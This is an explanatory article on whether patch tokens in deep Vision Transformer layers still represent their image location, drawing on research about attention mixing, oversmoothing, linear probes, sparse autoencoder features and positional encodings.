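# Do patch tokens in deep Vision Transformer layers still represent their own image location?

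## What is a patch token, and what would it mean for it to represent its location?

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches. It turns each patch into a vector, called a patch token, and then updates all the vectors together in each layer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, until then used mainly for text, to images with as few changes as possible. ViTs have since become the standard backbone for image understanding (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, 2026), and they also serve as the image encoders in models that combine vision and language.

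A patch token starts out as a description of one patch, but by the last layer it has taken in information from many others. People who inspect these models tend to compute a score for each late token and display it over the patch where the token began, which assumes that the token still describes that patch. Whether this assumption is justified depends on what "represents its location" means, and the phrase has at least four meanings.

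### From pixels to tokens

The running example is ViT-B/16, the "Base" model with patches 16 pixels wide, applied to an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The image divides into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 768 numbers. A learned matrix $E$ maps these to a vector of $D = 768$ dimensions. Because the input and output have the same number of dimensions, $E$ can be invertible, and if it is, the initial token still contains every pixel value in its patch.

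The model then adds a second learned vector that depends only on the patch's place in the grid. For patch $i$ with pixel values $x_i$ and position vector $e_i$, the starting token is

$$z_i^0 = x_i E + e_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 196.$$

The model also adds a class token (CLS) to the sequence. This token doesn't correspond to any patch and starts as the same learned vector for every image. The resulting 197 tokens pass through 12 blocks.

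The position vector matters because attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, ignores order. Without position vectors, shuffling the patches would shuffle the patch tokens in the same way and leave the class token unchanged. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 without them. In a test with five labelled images per class, its accuracy on ImageNet, the usual benchmark of labelled photographs, was 61.4%, compared with 64.2% with position vectors. Position therefore helps, but a model can classify fairly well without information about where each patch is. Instead of adding a position vector, many newer models rotate the vectors that attention compares, using angles that depend on each patch's row and column.

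### What one block does

Each block has an attention step and a feed-forward step. Before each of them, a normalisation (LN) rescales every token. In the attention step, 12 heads work in parallel. A head computes three vectors of 64 dimensions from each token: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ and turns the results into weights that are positive and sum to one:

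$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{64})}.$$

The head's result for token $i$ is the weighted sum of all the value vectors, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. Suppose token $i$ started as a patch of bare floor in a photograph with pills spilled elsewhere. If the head gives a weight of 0.05 to the floor token and a total of 0.7 to the pill tokens, then most of the result that goes into the floor token comes from the pill tokens.

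It goes in by addition. With $W^h$ for the matrix that maps head $h$ back to 768 dimensions, the block computes

$$\hat z_i = z_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{12} \sum_j A^h_{ij} v^h_j W^h, \qquad z_i^{\ell} = \hat z_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\hat z_i)).$$

The MLP, or feed-forward step, is a small network that expands each token to 3,072 dimensions and then reduces it back to 768. It processes each token separately, so tokens exchange information only in attention.

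Both steps add to what was there, so a token after the last block is the sum of the patch embedding, the position vector, 12 attention outputs and 12 feed-forward outputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They worked on language models, but the arithmetic is the same. A layer's output stays in the stream until another layer cancels it, and they saw hints that some components do this. They prefer "residual stream" to "embedding" because they believe part of the stream at one token is often reserved for information about *other* tokens, which is the worry about heatmaps.

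### Nothing in the design ties a deep token to its patch

The softmax weights above are never exactly zero, so every token receives information from every other token in the first block. From then on, the architecture doesn't limit how much of a token's content comes from other tokens.

Compare a convolutional network, the older standard for images. Each of its units computes its value from a small window of the layer below, so only a bounded region of the image can affect it. That region is the unit's receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width for layers with window sizes $k_l$ and step sizes $s_l$:

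$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i.$$

Three convolutional layers with windows 3 pixels wide and steps of 1 have a receptive field 7 pixels wide. In a ViT, the receptive field covers the whole image after one block.

Convolutional features can also have receptive fields as large as the image. The same formula gives 212 pixels for the final features of VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50, two widely used convolutional networks, and 483 is more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image. But convolution favours the centre of the receptive field, because central pixels reach a unit by many more paths than pixels at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence therefore falls off roughly like a bell curve. Under their assumptions, the effective receptive field, the part with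 substantial influence, grows only with the square root of depth, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to depth. Much of this holds before training, when the weights are random.

A ViT's residual stream makes it easier for a token to keep its local content, though it doesn't guarantee this, because it carries the original patch embedding forward unless something cancels it. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) were surprised to find that activations stay local deep into ViT-B/16, and concluded that the model learns to preserve spatial information. If locality is learned, it can differ between trained models, as can the distance over which attention reaches.

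### What training asks of a patch token

Four kinds of training recur in this literature.

- Supervised training with a class token predicts a human-given label from the final class token.
- Supervised training with global average pooling (GAP) drops the class token and predicts the label from the average of all final patch tokens.
- CLIP trains an image encoder together with a text encoder so that each image's vector matches its own caption better than other captions.
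- DINO-style self-distillation uses no labels: it trains a network to match, on one crop of an image, the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on another crop.

None of these, in its basic form, compares a patch token with its patch. In a supervised model with a class token, the patch tokens that leave block 12 do not reach the classifier, and earlier patch tokens affect the prediction only through the information other tokens later take from them. GAP uses the final patch tokens, but it rewards each one for evidence about the whole image's label. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the class token and GAP gave about equal accuracy after they tuned the learning rate for each, so a model's accuracy does not show which one it used.

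Some training objectives do tie each token to its own patch. The same team corrupted half of the patch embeddings and trained the model to predict each corrupted patch's average colour from its own token. Their ViT-B/16 then reached 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet, 4 percentage points below supervised pre-training. DINOv2, a successor of DINO, also includes a loss on individual patch tokens.

### Four senses of "represents its location"

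For a token that started at patch $i$, locality can mean any of the following.

1. *Position*: a simple readout of the token gives the row and column of patch $i$.
2. *Content*: the token still allows someone to recover what patch $i$ looked like, or at least to pick patch $i$ out from the other patches of the image.
3. *Cause*: of all 196 patches, patch $i$ has the greatest influence on the token's value.
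4. *Meaning*: what the token encodes is true of the region that patch $i$ covers.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a study of the language model BERT, gives a precise form of the content sense. There, a deep token is identifiable if a learned map sends it closer to its own input token than to any other in the same sentence. For the cause sense, *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) measured effective receptive fields in ViTs by taking the gradient of a deep token with respect to the input image. The larger the gradient at a pixel, the more a small change there would alter the token. A patch can have the greatest influence on a token and still contribute little of its value. If a token owed 8% of its value to its own patch and the rest equally to the others, each other patch would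 contribute under 0.5%. Its own patch would be the largest cause by a factor of about seventeen, even though 92% of the value came from other patches.

The photograph with the pills is a real case from *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, in which Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) examined a feature of a CLIP model that they labelled "Despair". On this image, the feature was most active at a token on the background floor. They traced the activation to the spilled pills, and the feature fired only where such pills appeared together with a frowning face. The floor did not produce the activation, and "Despair" does not describe the floor, so this feature at this token does not represent the floor by cause or by meaning. The token could also have kept its grid position or some trace of the floor, since a token holds many features at once, but the study leaves this open.

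Each sense can hold for a token while another fails. The floor token began as the sum of a patch embedding and a position vector, so later layers could cancel the floor's texture and leave the coordinates intact. The token would then represent its position but not its content. The reverse could happen in the model that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained without position vectors. A token there may keep every detail of the floorboards, but we could only guess its place on the grid from the fact that floors tend to be at the bottom.

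A token can also pass on content but fail on cause. The attention heads may have added much more information about the pill than the token holds about the floor, but a faint trace of the original patch is enough to identify it among 196. The reverse is possible if the model uses only the fact that the patch is blank. Replacing the floor with a patterned rug would then transform the token, so its own patch is the main cause, but any other blank patch would have produced the same token, so the particular floor can't be recovered. Such a token may fail on meaning too. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) describes "rogue tokens" on nearly uniform regions that carry class information about the whole image in place of local content.

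Meaning without cause is the least worrying combination and is probably common. For example, a patch on the cheek of the frowning face shows bare skin, but its token may encode "face". That is true of the region, even though the evidence came from the eyes and mouth. Han and colleagues describe a similar case, a "roaring face" feature that requires eyes and nose together and does not respond to an open mouth alone.

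### Reading a token: probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a property from a token while the ViT stays frozen. To test the position sense, the probe predicts which of 196 grid cells the token occupies, so guessing is right about 0.5% of the time. To test for global content, it predicts the image's label. If a probe succeeds, the token contains the information in an easily readable form, but the result doesn't show where the information came from or whether the model ever uses it. Mannes and colleagues stress this limit and therefore pair each probe with an intervention on the model.

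A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no property chosen in advance. It rewrites a token $z$ as a combination of a few directions out of a large set:

$$f(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(z - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat z = W_{\text{dec}} f(z) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training minimises $\lVert z - \hat z \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(z) \rVert_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most entries of $f(z)$ at zero. Each entry is a feature, and researchers name it by looking at the patches where it is most active. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) used 24,576 features for the tokens of a CLIP ViT-B/16. One feature responded to Brazilian imagery, from city views to the flag. They also changed single features and rebuilt the tokens. Suppressing "sand" or "grass"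 removed that class from a segmentation without changing the rest of the scene.

An SAE of this kind trains on randomly drawn tokens, with no separate record of each token's position. The place where a feature appears on an image is the starting patch of the token where it fires. Naming features from their most active patches therefore assumes that tokens represent their locations in the meaning sense, and this assumption fails for the "Despair" feature.

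### Why heatmaps depend on the answer

A token heatmap shows 196 numbers, one per patch token, as a coloured 14 by 14 grid enlarged to the size of the image. The numbers may be attention weights, SAE activations or class scores. This method produces a picture regardless of what the tokens contain.

Brunner and colleagues noticed the same habit in work on language. Researchers drew attention as lines between words, although it runs between mixtures of words. They also added up the attention to one position across layers, although the mixture at that position may change from layer to layer. Attention rollout, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues used for their attention maps, is an early attempt to account for this mixing. It averages the attention weights over heads and multiplies the resulting matrices across successive layers, so that a path through several tokens counts towards the patch where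 it started.

Many heatmaps look right, which is part of the difficulty. Ghiasi and colleagues show an image of a lizard on a gravel road in which a feature from layer 5 is bright on the gravel and dark on the lizard. The "Despair" map is just as easy to draw, but its brightest patch is on the floor.

What must be true of a token depends on how someone uses the map. Someone outlining the gravel needs the meaning sense to hold and can ignore where the evidence came from. A doctor who takes the bright patch on a scan as the reason for a model's diagnosis needs the cause sense to hold. Even a probe that reads the token's row and column perfectly would not help the doctor.

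## How far does information travel between tokens as depth grows?

Any patch can affect any token after one block of a ViT, so how much of a late token comes from elsewhere in the image depends on training rather than on the architecture. Training determines how much weight attention puts on distant tokens and how much of its old value each token keeps, and the latter matters more.

### How far attention reaches

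Raghu and colleagues made the measurements that later work starts from. One of them is attention distance, the average distance in pixels between a token's own patch and the patches it attends to. For a head with weights $A_{ij}$ and patch centres $p_i$, it is

$$d = \frac{1}{196} \sum_{i=1}^{196} \sum_{j=1}^{196} A_{ij} \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert.$$

A head in which each token attended only to itself would have an attention distance of 0. On a 224-pixel image, a head in which each token attended equally to all tokens would have an attention distance of about 117 pixels.

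The team averaged this over 5,000 images for large ViTs pre-trained on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million images. In the two lowest layers, some heads were local and others reached across the image. In the two highest layers, every head was global. The early local heads depended on the amount of training data. ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 didn't develop them when trained only on ImageNet, and also classified much worse, while the smaller ViT-B/32 did develop them. A large model trained on too little data can therefore mix information from across the whole image even in its lowest layers.

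Newer models only partly follow this pattern. *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) again found that attention distance rises with depth in a CLIP model. But in *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-layer ViT with DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, and found that its attention was most local around layer 11 and then broadened. They also trained models that began with four layers and grew to 24 by copying blocks. In the grown DINOv3 models, attention was local at layers 3 to 6. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches, alternated between global and local attention every four layers when grown this way. The grown models had the same final architecture as the ordinary ones, so we can't infer a layer's attention distance from its depth alone.

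An average distance also doesn't show how attention is divided between nearby and distant patches. *MEROS* (Yu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examined DINOv3 on five photographs, each 2,048 pixels wide and divided into 16,384 patches. It compared the 16 by 16 tile of patches containing a token, which is 1.6% of the patches, with the rest of the image. In layers 6 and 11, the tile received a median of 6–16% of the attention and the patches outside it received 72–90%, with the remainder going to the class token and other tokens without a patch. Yet a patch inside the tile got 4.3 to 13.5 times as much weight as one outside.

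The same team then replaced the distant patches with a sparse random sample of them, without retraining. Across 17 segmentation settings on seven models, the median drop in mIoU, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, was only 0.17 points. If tokens depended heavily on details of particular distant patches, a random sample would often miss those details. The information tokens take from far away is probably closer to a broad average of the scene.

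Attention distance measures only how far apart two tokens' original patches are in the image. By layer 11, a token from the far side of the image may hold information that came from a patch right next to the token attending to it.

### What a token keeps

Attention weights also don't measure how much of the incoming information ends up in the token. To estimate this, Raghu and colleagues measured the effective receptive field of the central token, averaged over 32 images. ViT fields were wider than those of a ResNet in the early layers and became global about midway through the network, but they still had a strong peak at the token's own patch.

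Repeating the measurement on each attention step's output, before the model adds it to the residual stream, showed where the peak came from. In later layers, a token's own patch no longer dominated this output. Attention was bringing in information from the whole image, so the peak came from what the stream already carried.

Receptive fields in ViTs widen with depth because of training. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) found that gradient-based receptive fields grew from layer to layer in trained ViTs but hardly at all in untrained ones. In convolutional networks, by contrast, much of the receptive field's shape is there before training.

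Raghu and colleagues also compared the length of the vector on the skip connection, $z$, with the length of what the attention or feed-forward step adds to it, $f(z)$. When the ratio $\lVert z \rVert / \lVert f(z) \rVert$ is high, the step changes the token little. By this measure, the class token barely changed in the first half of a ViT-B/16, while the patch tokens changed a lot. In the second half, the patch tokens changed little and the class token changed quickly, mostly through feed-forward steps.

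This makes sense for a model that classifies from its class token. Its final patch tokens don't reach the classifier, so changing them in the last blocks does little to improve classification. This also helps explain why the same team found that interior tokens in the last layer of such models were still most similar to their own patches.

When ViTs were trained without a skip connection in one block, the representations before and after that block had little in common. Training without one in the middle of the network lowered performance by 4%.

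However, these results are averages, and the receptive fields were measured only for the central token. A few tokens, like the one on the floor in the "Despair" photograph, could get nearly all their information from other parts of the image without visibly changing the results.

### A simple model of mixing

A small calculation shows why the kept share is so important. Suppose that each block keeps a share $r$ of every token and replaces the rest with an equal mixture of all 197 tokens, including the token itself. Let $x_i$ be the starting value of token $i$ and $\bar x$ the average of all the starting values. This kind of mixing never changes the average, so after $L$ blocks

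$$z_i^L = r^L x_i + (1 - r^L)\,\bar x,$$

and the weight of the token's own patch is

$$w_{\text{own}} = r^L + \frac{1 - r^L}{197}.$$

| Share kept per block | Own patch after 12 blocks | Each other token after 12 blocks | Own patch after 24 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.7 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 7.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 29% | 0.4% | 8.4% |
| 0.95 | 54% | 0.2% | 30% |

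The kept share $r$ compounds with each block, so small differences in $r$ have large effects in deep layers. At $r = 0.5$, a token's own patch contributes almost exactly as much to its value after 12 blocks as any other single patch does. At $r = 0.9$, its own patch contributes nearly 80 times as much as any other single patch, although 71% of the token's value still comes from other patches combined. Its own patch contributes more than half only if $r$ exceeds about 0.94.

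If the share varies from block to block, the product of the shares replaces $r^L$. Suppose that six early blocks each keep a share of 0.7 and six late ones each keep 0.95, which roughly imitates the pattern in ViT-B/16. The own patch then has a weight of 9%, since the late blocks do not restore the weight lost in the early ones.

The model is too simple to give a figure for a real ViT. A skip vector nine times as long as the addition doesn't imply $r = 0.9$, because the effect of an addition also depends on its direction. It can point in a new direction and leave the old content untouched, or point the opposite way and cancel it. The model also has no feed-forward steps and treats all tokens alike. Attention rollout replaces the even spreading with measured attention weights but still ignores how each head transforms the information it moves.

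How much of a token comes from its own patch also depends on whether blocks mix information evenly across the image. If each block keeps half of a token and takes the other half only from the 3 by 3 square of patches centred on it, then after 12 blocks the token's own patch has a weight of about 4%, away from the image's edges, compared with 0.5% under even mixing. The 5 by 5 square centred on that patch contributes more than 60% of the token, compared with 13% under even mixing. Such a token is a poor guide to its exact patch but a reasonable guide to its neighbourhood, which may be enough for a coarse heatmap.

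### Does repeated attention make tokens alike?

In the mixing model, every token drifts towards the same average $\bar x$, an effect called oversmoothing. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) compares it to stirring dollops of paint, which swirl at first and end up as a single colour. If oversmoothing were complete in a ViT, all 196 patch tokens would be identical, and a token's place on the heatmap would be meaningless.

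Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved a strong version for networks made of attention alone, with no skip connections or feed-forward steps. Let $\rho_L$ be the size of what remains of the tokens after layer $L$ when we subtract the single vector that fits them all best. If the tokens are identical, it is zero. With $H$ heads, queries of dimension $d_{qk}$ and a bound $\beta$ on the size of the weights, they showed that

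$$\rho_L \le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\,\rho_0^{\,3^L}, \qquad c = 4H\beta / \sqrt{d_{qk}}.$$

Each layer roughly cubes the differences between tokens. If $c = 1$ and the differences start at 0.1, the bound is 0.001 after one layer and a billionth after two. The differences are cubed because attention scores compare pairs of tokens. When tokens differ by a small amount, their attention patterns differ by the square of that amount, and attention then applies those patterns to the small differences, which gives the third factor. The tokens end up as copies of one vector, so the matrix that contains them has rank one, which is why the effect is called rank collapse.

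The theorem guarantees collapse only for small enough weights and starting differences. With ViT-B's 12 heads and 64-dimensional queries, $\beta$ would have to be below one sixth. In practice, Dong and colleagues saw collapse well beyond that range. Three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, all collapsed rapidly without skip connections.

Skip connections change this outcome. If we ignore feed-forward steps, each token is a sum over paths, and at every layer a path either goes through one head or bypasses attention. A 12-layer ViT with 12 heads per layer has 9,504 paths that use two heads, 144 that use one, and a single path that uses none and so carries the original patch embedding unmixed. Dong and colleagues proved that, for infinitely many choices of weights, the differences between tokens do not shrink, however deep the network is. On toy tasks such as sorting letters, they found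 that most of the accuracy came from short paths, which use few heads, while the output of long paths was little better than guessing.

Ali, Galanti and Wolf (2023), in *Centered Self-Attention Layers*, nevertheless argued that repeated attention "inevitably leads to oversmoothing". Their proofs don't establish this for a trained ViT, because they leave out the skip connection, fix the value matrix to the identity and use either shared or random weights. Their experiment is stronger evidence. They trained a model to outline objects using only image-level labels, and changed its attention so that each token's weights sum to zero instead of one. The mIoU of the final layer's class map rose from 28.1% to 56.1%. Smoothing had evidently been damaging this map, which is the kind people lay over images.

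Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, worked out when collapse occurs if the skip connection stays. They simplified the network to one head with the same attention matrix $A$ and the same combined value-and-output matrix $H$ in every layer. The tokens then break down into patterns across the image, and each layer multiplies a pattern by

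$$1 + \lambda^H \lambda^A,$$

where $\lambda^A$ and $\lambda^H$ are eigenvalues of the two matrices. The pattern in which all tokens are equal has $\lambda^A = 1$, the largest possible value. Patterns in which tokens differ have smaller values.

For a pattern of differences with $\lambda^A = 0.1$, if $\lambda^H = 0.5$, the common part grows 130-fold over 12 layers while the differences grow 1.8-fold, so the tokens become alike. If $\lambda^H = -0.5$, the head subtracts the average. The common part shrinks to 0.02% of its size while the differences keep 54% of theirs, so the tokens become more distinct. Without the skip connection, the multiplier is just $\lambda^H \lambda^A$, and the common part always grows relative to the differences.

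Like the theories it answers, this one describes a simplified network. Its results hold in the limit of infinite depth, and the paper could not extend them to normalisation or feed-forward steps. It also tested trained models. In four ImageNet ViTs, tokens became more alike with depth, although the 12-layer models kept a fairly high rank. In a tiny ViT for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, tokens became *less* alike. Skip connections therefore make collapse avoidable, but whether a given model approaches it has to be measured.

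### Similar tokens aren't necessarily mixed tokens

Most of this evidence rests on how similar tokens are, but similarity is an unreliable sign that tokens have exchanged information. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, tracked the average cosine similarity between patch tokens, which is 1 when they all point the same way. In ViT-B/16, it was 0.54 for the patch embeddings alone, before any attention. Adding the position vectors lowered it to 0.21. The similarity then stayed near 0.25 through the middle blocks and rose to 0.69 at the end.

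For tokens of equal length, 0.69 means that 69% of their squared length lies in a part they all share. The other 31% can still distinguish them. Some of the shared part may also be the same for every image, and that portion would carry no information about a particular image.

Krishna Kumar removes the shared part by subtracting each image's average token before measuring similarity, and the final similarity in ViT-B/16 drops to 0.005. But the subtraction itself largely determines this result. After it, 196 vectors of equal length must have an average similarity of exactly $-1/195$, or about $-0.005$, however small the differences between them were. So a value near zero isn't evidence that tokens have stayed distinct.

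Smoothing is not always a defect, because differences between tokens can be unhelpful when every token is supposed to support the same label. Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, replaced the attention matrix $P$ in some heads with $I - P$. Such a head computes the difference between each token and its attention-weighted average, which lets the model shrink or enlarge that difference directly. In models trained to classify, the tokens of an image became more alike as the number of these heads grew. Replacing all 12 heads raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.12% to 77.04%, and replacing three raised accuracy on ImageNet from 81.45% to 82.73%.

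When Zhang and Papyan trained a small ViT with DINO, replacing three of its six heads raised segmentation from 30.27 to 32.11 mIoU, while replacing all six gave 30.04, no better than the original. If smoothing simply erased location, segmentation should suffer, because it needs different answers in different places. Smoothing probably acts mostly between tokens that attend strongly to each other, so tokens on the same dog can converge on "dog" while remaining different from the grass. These tokens would still be local in the meaning sense, because they describe their regions correctly, but it would be harder to tell which part of the dog each one came from. Higher accuracy on a task is therefore weak evidence that tokens have stayed local.

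### The Information Scrambling Index

A more direct test is to find which tokens a patch's original content can be recovered from. Krishna Kumar trained two linear decoders at each layer to reconstruct the patch embeddings from before the model added position vectors. The self-only decoder rebuilds each patch from its own token. The all-to-all decoder also combines the tokens using a learned 196 by 196 matrix. Each decoder scores 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 if it does no better than predicting zeros. The Information Scrambling Index is the all-to-all score minus the self-only score, so it measures how much the other tokens improve the reconstruction.

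| Model | Self-only, first block | Self-only, last block | All-to-all, last block | Index, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 0.658 | 0.035 | 0.034 | −0.001 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.785 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.009 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.898 | 0.143 | 0.174 | 0.031 |

The self-only score falls sharply with depth in all three models. In ViT-B/16 it drops to 0.376 by the third block, which fits the finding that early blocks change patch tokens the most. As a control, Krishna Kumar shuffled the target patches within each image, and the decoders did barely better than predicting zeros, so the scores reflect a real match between tokens and image locations.

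Krishna Kumar reads the index as showing three regimes: too little communication between tokens in ViT-S, a healthy amount in ViT-B and "chaotic diffusion" in ViT-L, where the index rises from 0.006 in the middle layers to 0.031. ViT-L's final classes were also less evenly arranged than ViT-B's. But the paper acknowledges that the evidence is a correlation across three ImageNet models, and a linear probe on ViT-L's class token was the most accurate of the three, at 85.5%. The index is negative in ViT-S because the all-to-all decoder scored lower than the self-only one. The all-to-all decoder could always match the self-only one by leaving the tokens uncombined, so its lower score must come from how it was fitted rather than from harmful mixing.

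The numbers are better evidence of locality than of healthy communication between tokens. Even in ViT-L's last block, a token alone yields 0.143 of the 0.174 that all the tokens yield together, so most of what these decoders can recover about a patch is still in that patch's own token. However, the all-to-all decoder combines tokens in the same way for every image, whereas attention depends on what the image shows. If a patch's content moved to the pills in one photograph and to a face in the next, this decoder couldn't recover it.

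### A small share can be enough

Mixing measures are most directly relevant to the cause sense of locality. They are less informative about the content sense, because even a small contribution from a patch can be enough to identify it.

The mixing model makes this plain. With $r = 0.5$, the own patch has a weight of 0.5% after 12 blocks. Subtract the average of all the tokens, though, and what remains of token $i$ is

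$$z_i^{12} - \bar x = \frac{x_i - \bar x}{4096}.$$

This patch's difference from the average is still present but 4,096 times smaller, and a linear readout could scale it back up if rounding errors didn't obscure it. Content can also disappear without any mixing between tokens, if the feed-forward steps keep only each patch's average brightness.

The same is true of position, which entered the token as part of $x_i$. A block can dilute the position vector along with everything else, or preserve it in directions that other information does not occupy. We can only find out which happens by trying to read the position from the token.

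## Can a deep token's grid position still be read from it?

A deep token's grid position can usually be read from it, but often only roughly. Just before the last block of one ViT, a linear probe identifies a token's exact grid cell about 90% of the time. In another ViT of the same size, it succeeds 8% of the time, still 16 times the rate expected from guessing. The way position enters the tokens explains part of this difference, and training explains much of the rest.

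### How position enters a token

A model with learned absolute embeddings adds its position vectors $e_i$ only once, before the first block, so the residual stream has to carry position forward from there. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried adding position vectors at every layer, but kept the single addition for their other experiments.

The position vector also influences attention. Write $u_i$ for the patch embedding and $M$ for the product of a head's query and key matrices. Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry without Position?*, split the attention score into four terms, which for the first block, leaving out scaling and normalisation, are

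$$(u_i + e_i)^\top M (u_j + e_j) = u_i^\top M u_j + u_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M u_j + e_i^\top M e_j.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the image, so it allows a head to attend more to, say, the patch directly to the left, whatever that patch shows.

Rotary embeddings add nothing to the residual stream. In every block, the model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the patch's row or column. For a pair that rotates at rate $\omega$ per row, with $r_i$ for the row of patch $i$ and $R_\theta$ for a rotation by $\theta$,

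$$(R_{\omega r_i} q_i) \cdot (R_{\omega r_j} k_j) = q_i \cdot R_{\omega (r_j - r_i)}\, k_j.$$

Only the offset between the two rows affects the score. The model doesn't rotate the values, so position affects a token only through which other tokens it attends to. But every block applies the rotations again, so a later block can restore position information that an earlier one lost.

### Reading position from shuffled images

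A probe might predict a token's row in an ordinary photograph from image content alone, since sky is usually near the top. To rule this out, *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (Mannes, 2026) shuffled the patch embeddings before the first block but left the position vectors in place. Slot 5 might then hold the pixels of patch 143 and the position vector for slot 5. If a probe still predicts "5", it must be using the position encoding.

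Mannes also introduced the spatial similarity-distance correlation, which ranks all pairs of patch tokens by cosine similarity and by closeness on the grid, then measures how well the two rankings agree. It's near 1 when nearby tokens are consistently more similar, and near 0 when distance makes no difference. On unshuffled images, untrained ViTs with no position encoding scored 0.57–0.64, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. On shuffled images, trained models without position encodings dropped to almost zero, while models with them kept much of their structure.

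Mannes and colleagues then applied both measures to larger pretrained models: four with absolute embeddings, four with rotary ones and a hybrid with both. The absolute models were all ViT-B/16. One learned from the labels of a large version of ImageNet and then from those of ordinary ImageNet. Two learned from ImageNet labels alone: AugReg, which relies on image augmentation and regularisation, and a model trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimisation method. The fourth was DINO. With the patches shuffled, linear probes named the exact cell this often:

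| Model | After 2 blocks | After 4 | After 6 | After 8 | After 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 100% | 95.1% | 44.7% | 26.8% | 8.1% |
| AugReg | 99.9% | 99.0% | 86.3% | 66.9% | 35.3% |
| DINO | 96.6% | 90.1% | 79.7% | 72.9% | 68.8% |
| Sharpness-aware | 100% | 100% | 97.5% | 94.4% | 91.3% |

Three of these models were trained on labels, and their scores span the whole range from 8% to 91%, so training on labels doesn't necessarily erase position. The scores are also lower bounds, because a better-fitted probe might be more accurate. For DINO's tokens after two blocks, the probe's accuracy rose from 96.6% to 99.9% when the team refitted it with a different procedure.

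Depth alone does not erase position either. Shi and colleagues probed VGGT, a model that estimates 3D geometry from several views of a scene. A small nonlinear probe recovered each token's row and column almost perfectly from the 13th of the 24 layers that combine the views.

### Twenty features that tile the grid

To find where the absolute models encode position, Mannes and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,840 features on each model's tokens after two blocks. For every grid cell, they kept the feature most selective for its row and the one most selective for its column. In the supervised model, this left only 20 features, ten for rows and ten for columns. Nine features in each group each covered a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns, and together the bands tiled the grid in order. The same bands were active on photographs of cockatoos, a golf cart and a volcano. The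 other three models had 18 to 24 such features.

Setting the 20 features to zero cut the probe's accuracy after two blocks to 22.9%. The accuracy was 99.7% when the tokens passed through the autoencoder unedited, and 99.1% with 20 random features zeroed instead. The similarity-distance correlation fell to 0.23 or below in all four models and didn't recover in later blocks.

These features don't hold all of the position information. An autoencoder never reproduces a token exactly, and when the team added the missing remainder back, probe accuracy recovered to 57–93%, depending on the model, while the correlation stayed at 0.07–0.25. So some of the position information identifies a token's cell without making neighbouring tokens alike. The team produced an extreme case by permuting the position vectors before the first block. Probe accuracy after two blocks was still about 100%, because each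 slot had its own fixed vector, but the correlation dropped to about 0.01, because the vectors no longer showed which slots were next to each other.

The models also use these positional features to classify images. The team swapped the features between patches and left everything else in each token unchanged. Using features from the same place in another image lowered ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.7 points. In the three models that have a classifier, using features from a different place in the same image lowered accuracy by 24 to 31 points more than that. In one case, this swap changed the prediction from a coffee pot to a water jug, although every pixel was the same. A ViT trained with position vectors comes to depend on them, even though one trained without them can classify fairly well.

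### Rotary models rebuild position

The same search found no comparable features in rotary models, so Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations instead. Without the row rotations, the row probe's accuracy fell to about 8%, close to the 7.1% expected from guessing among 14 rows, while the column probe stayed within 7 percentage points of its normal accuracy. Removing the column rotations lowered the column probe's accuracy and largely spared the row probe's.

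The team then removed all rotations from the first six blocks but kept them in the later ones. By the input to the last block, the four rotary models had recovered 50–71% of the gap between their similarity-distance correlation with no rotations and its normal level. Absolute models can't recover this way because they receive position only at the input.

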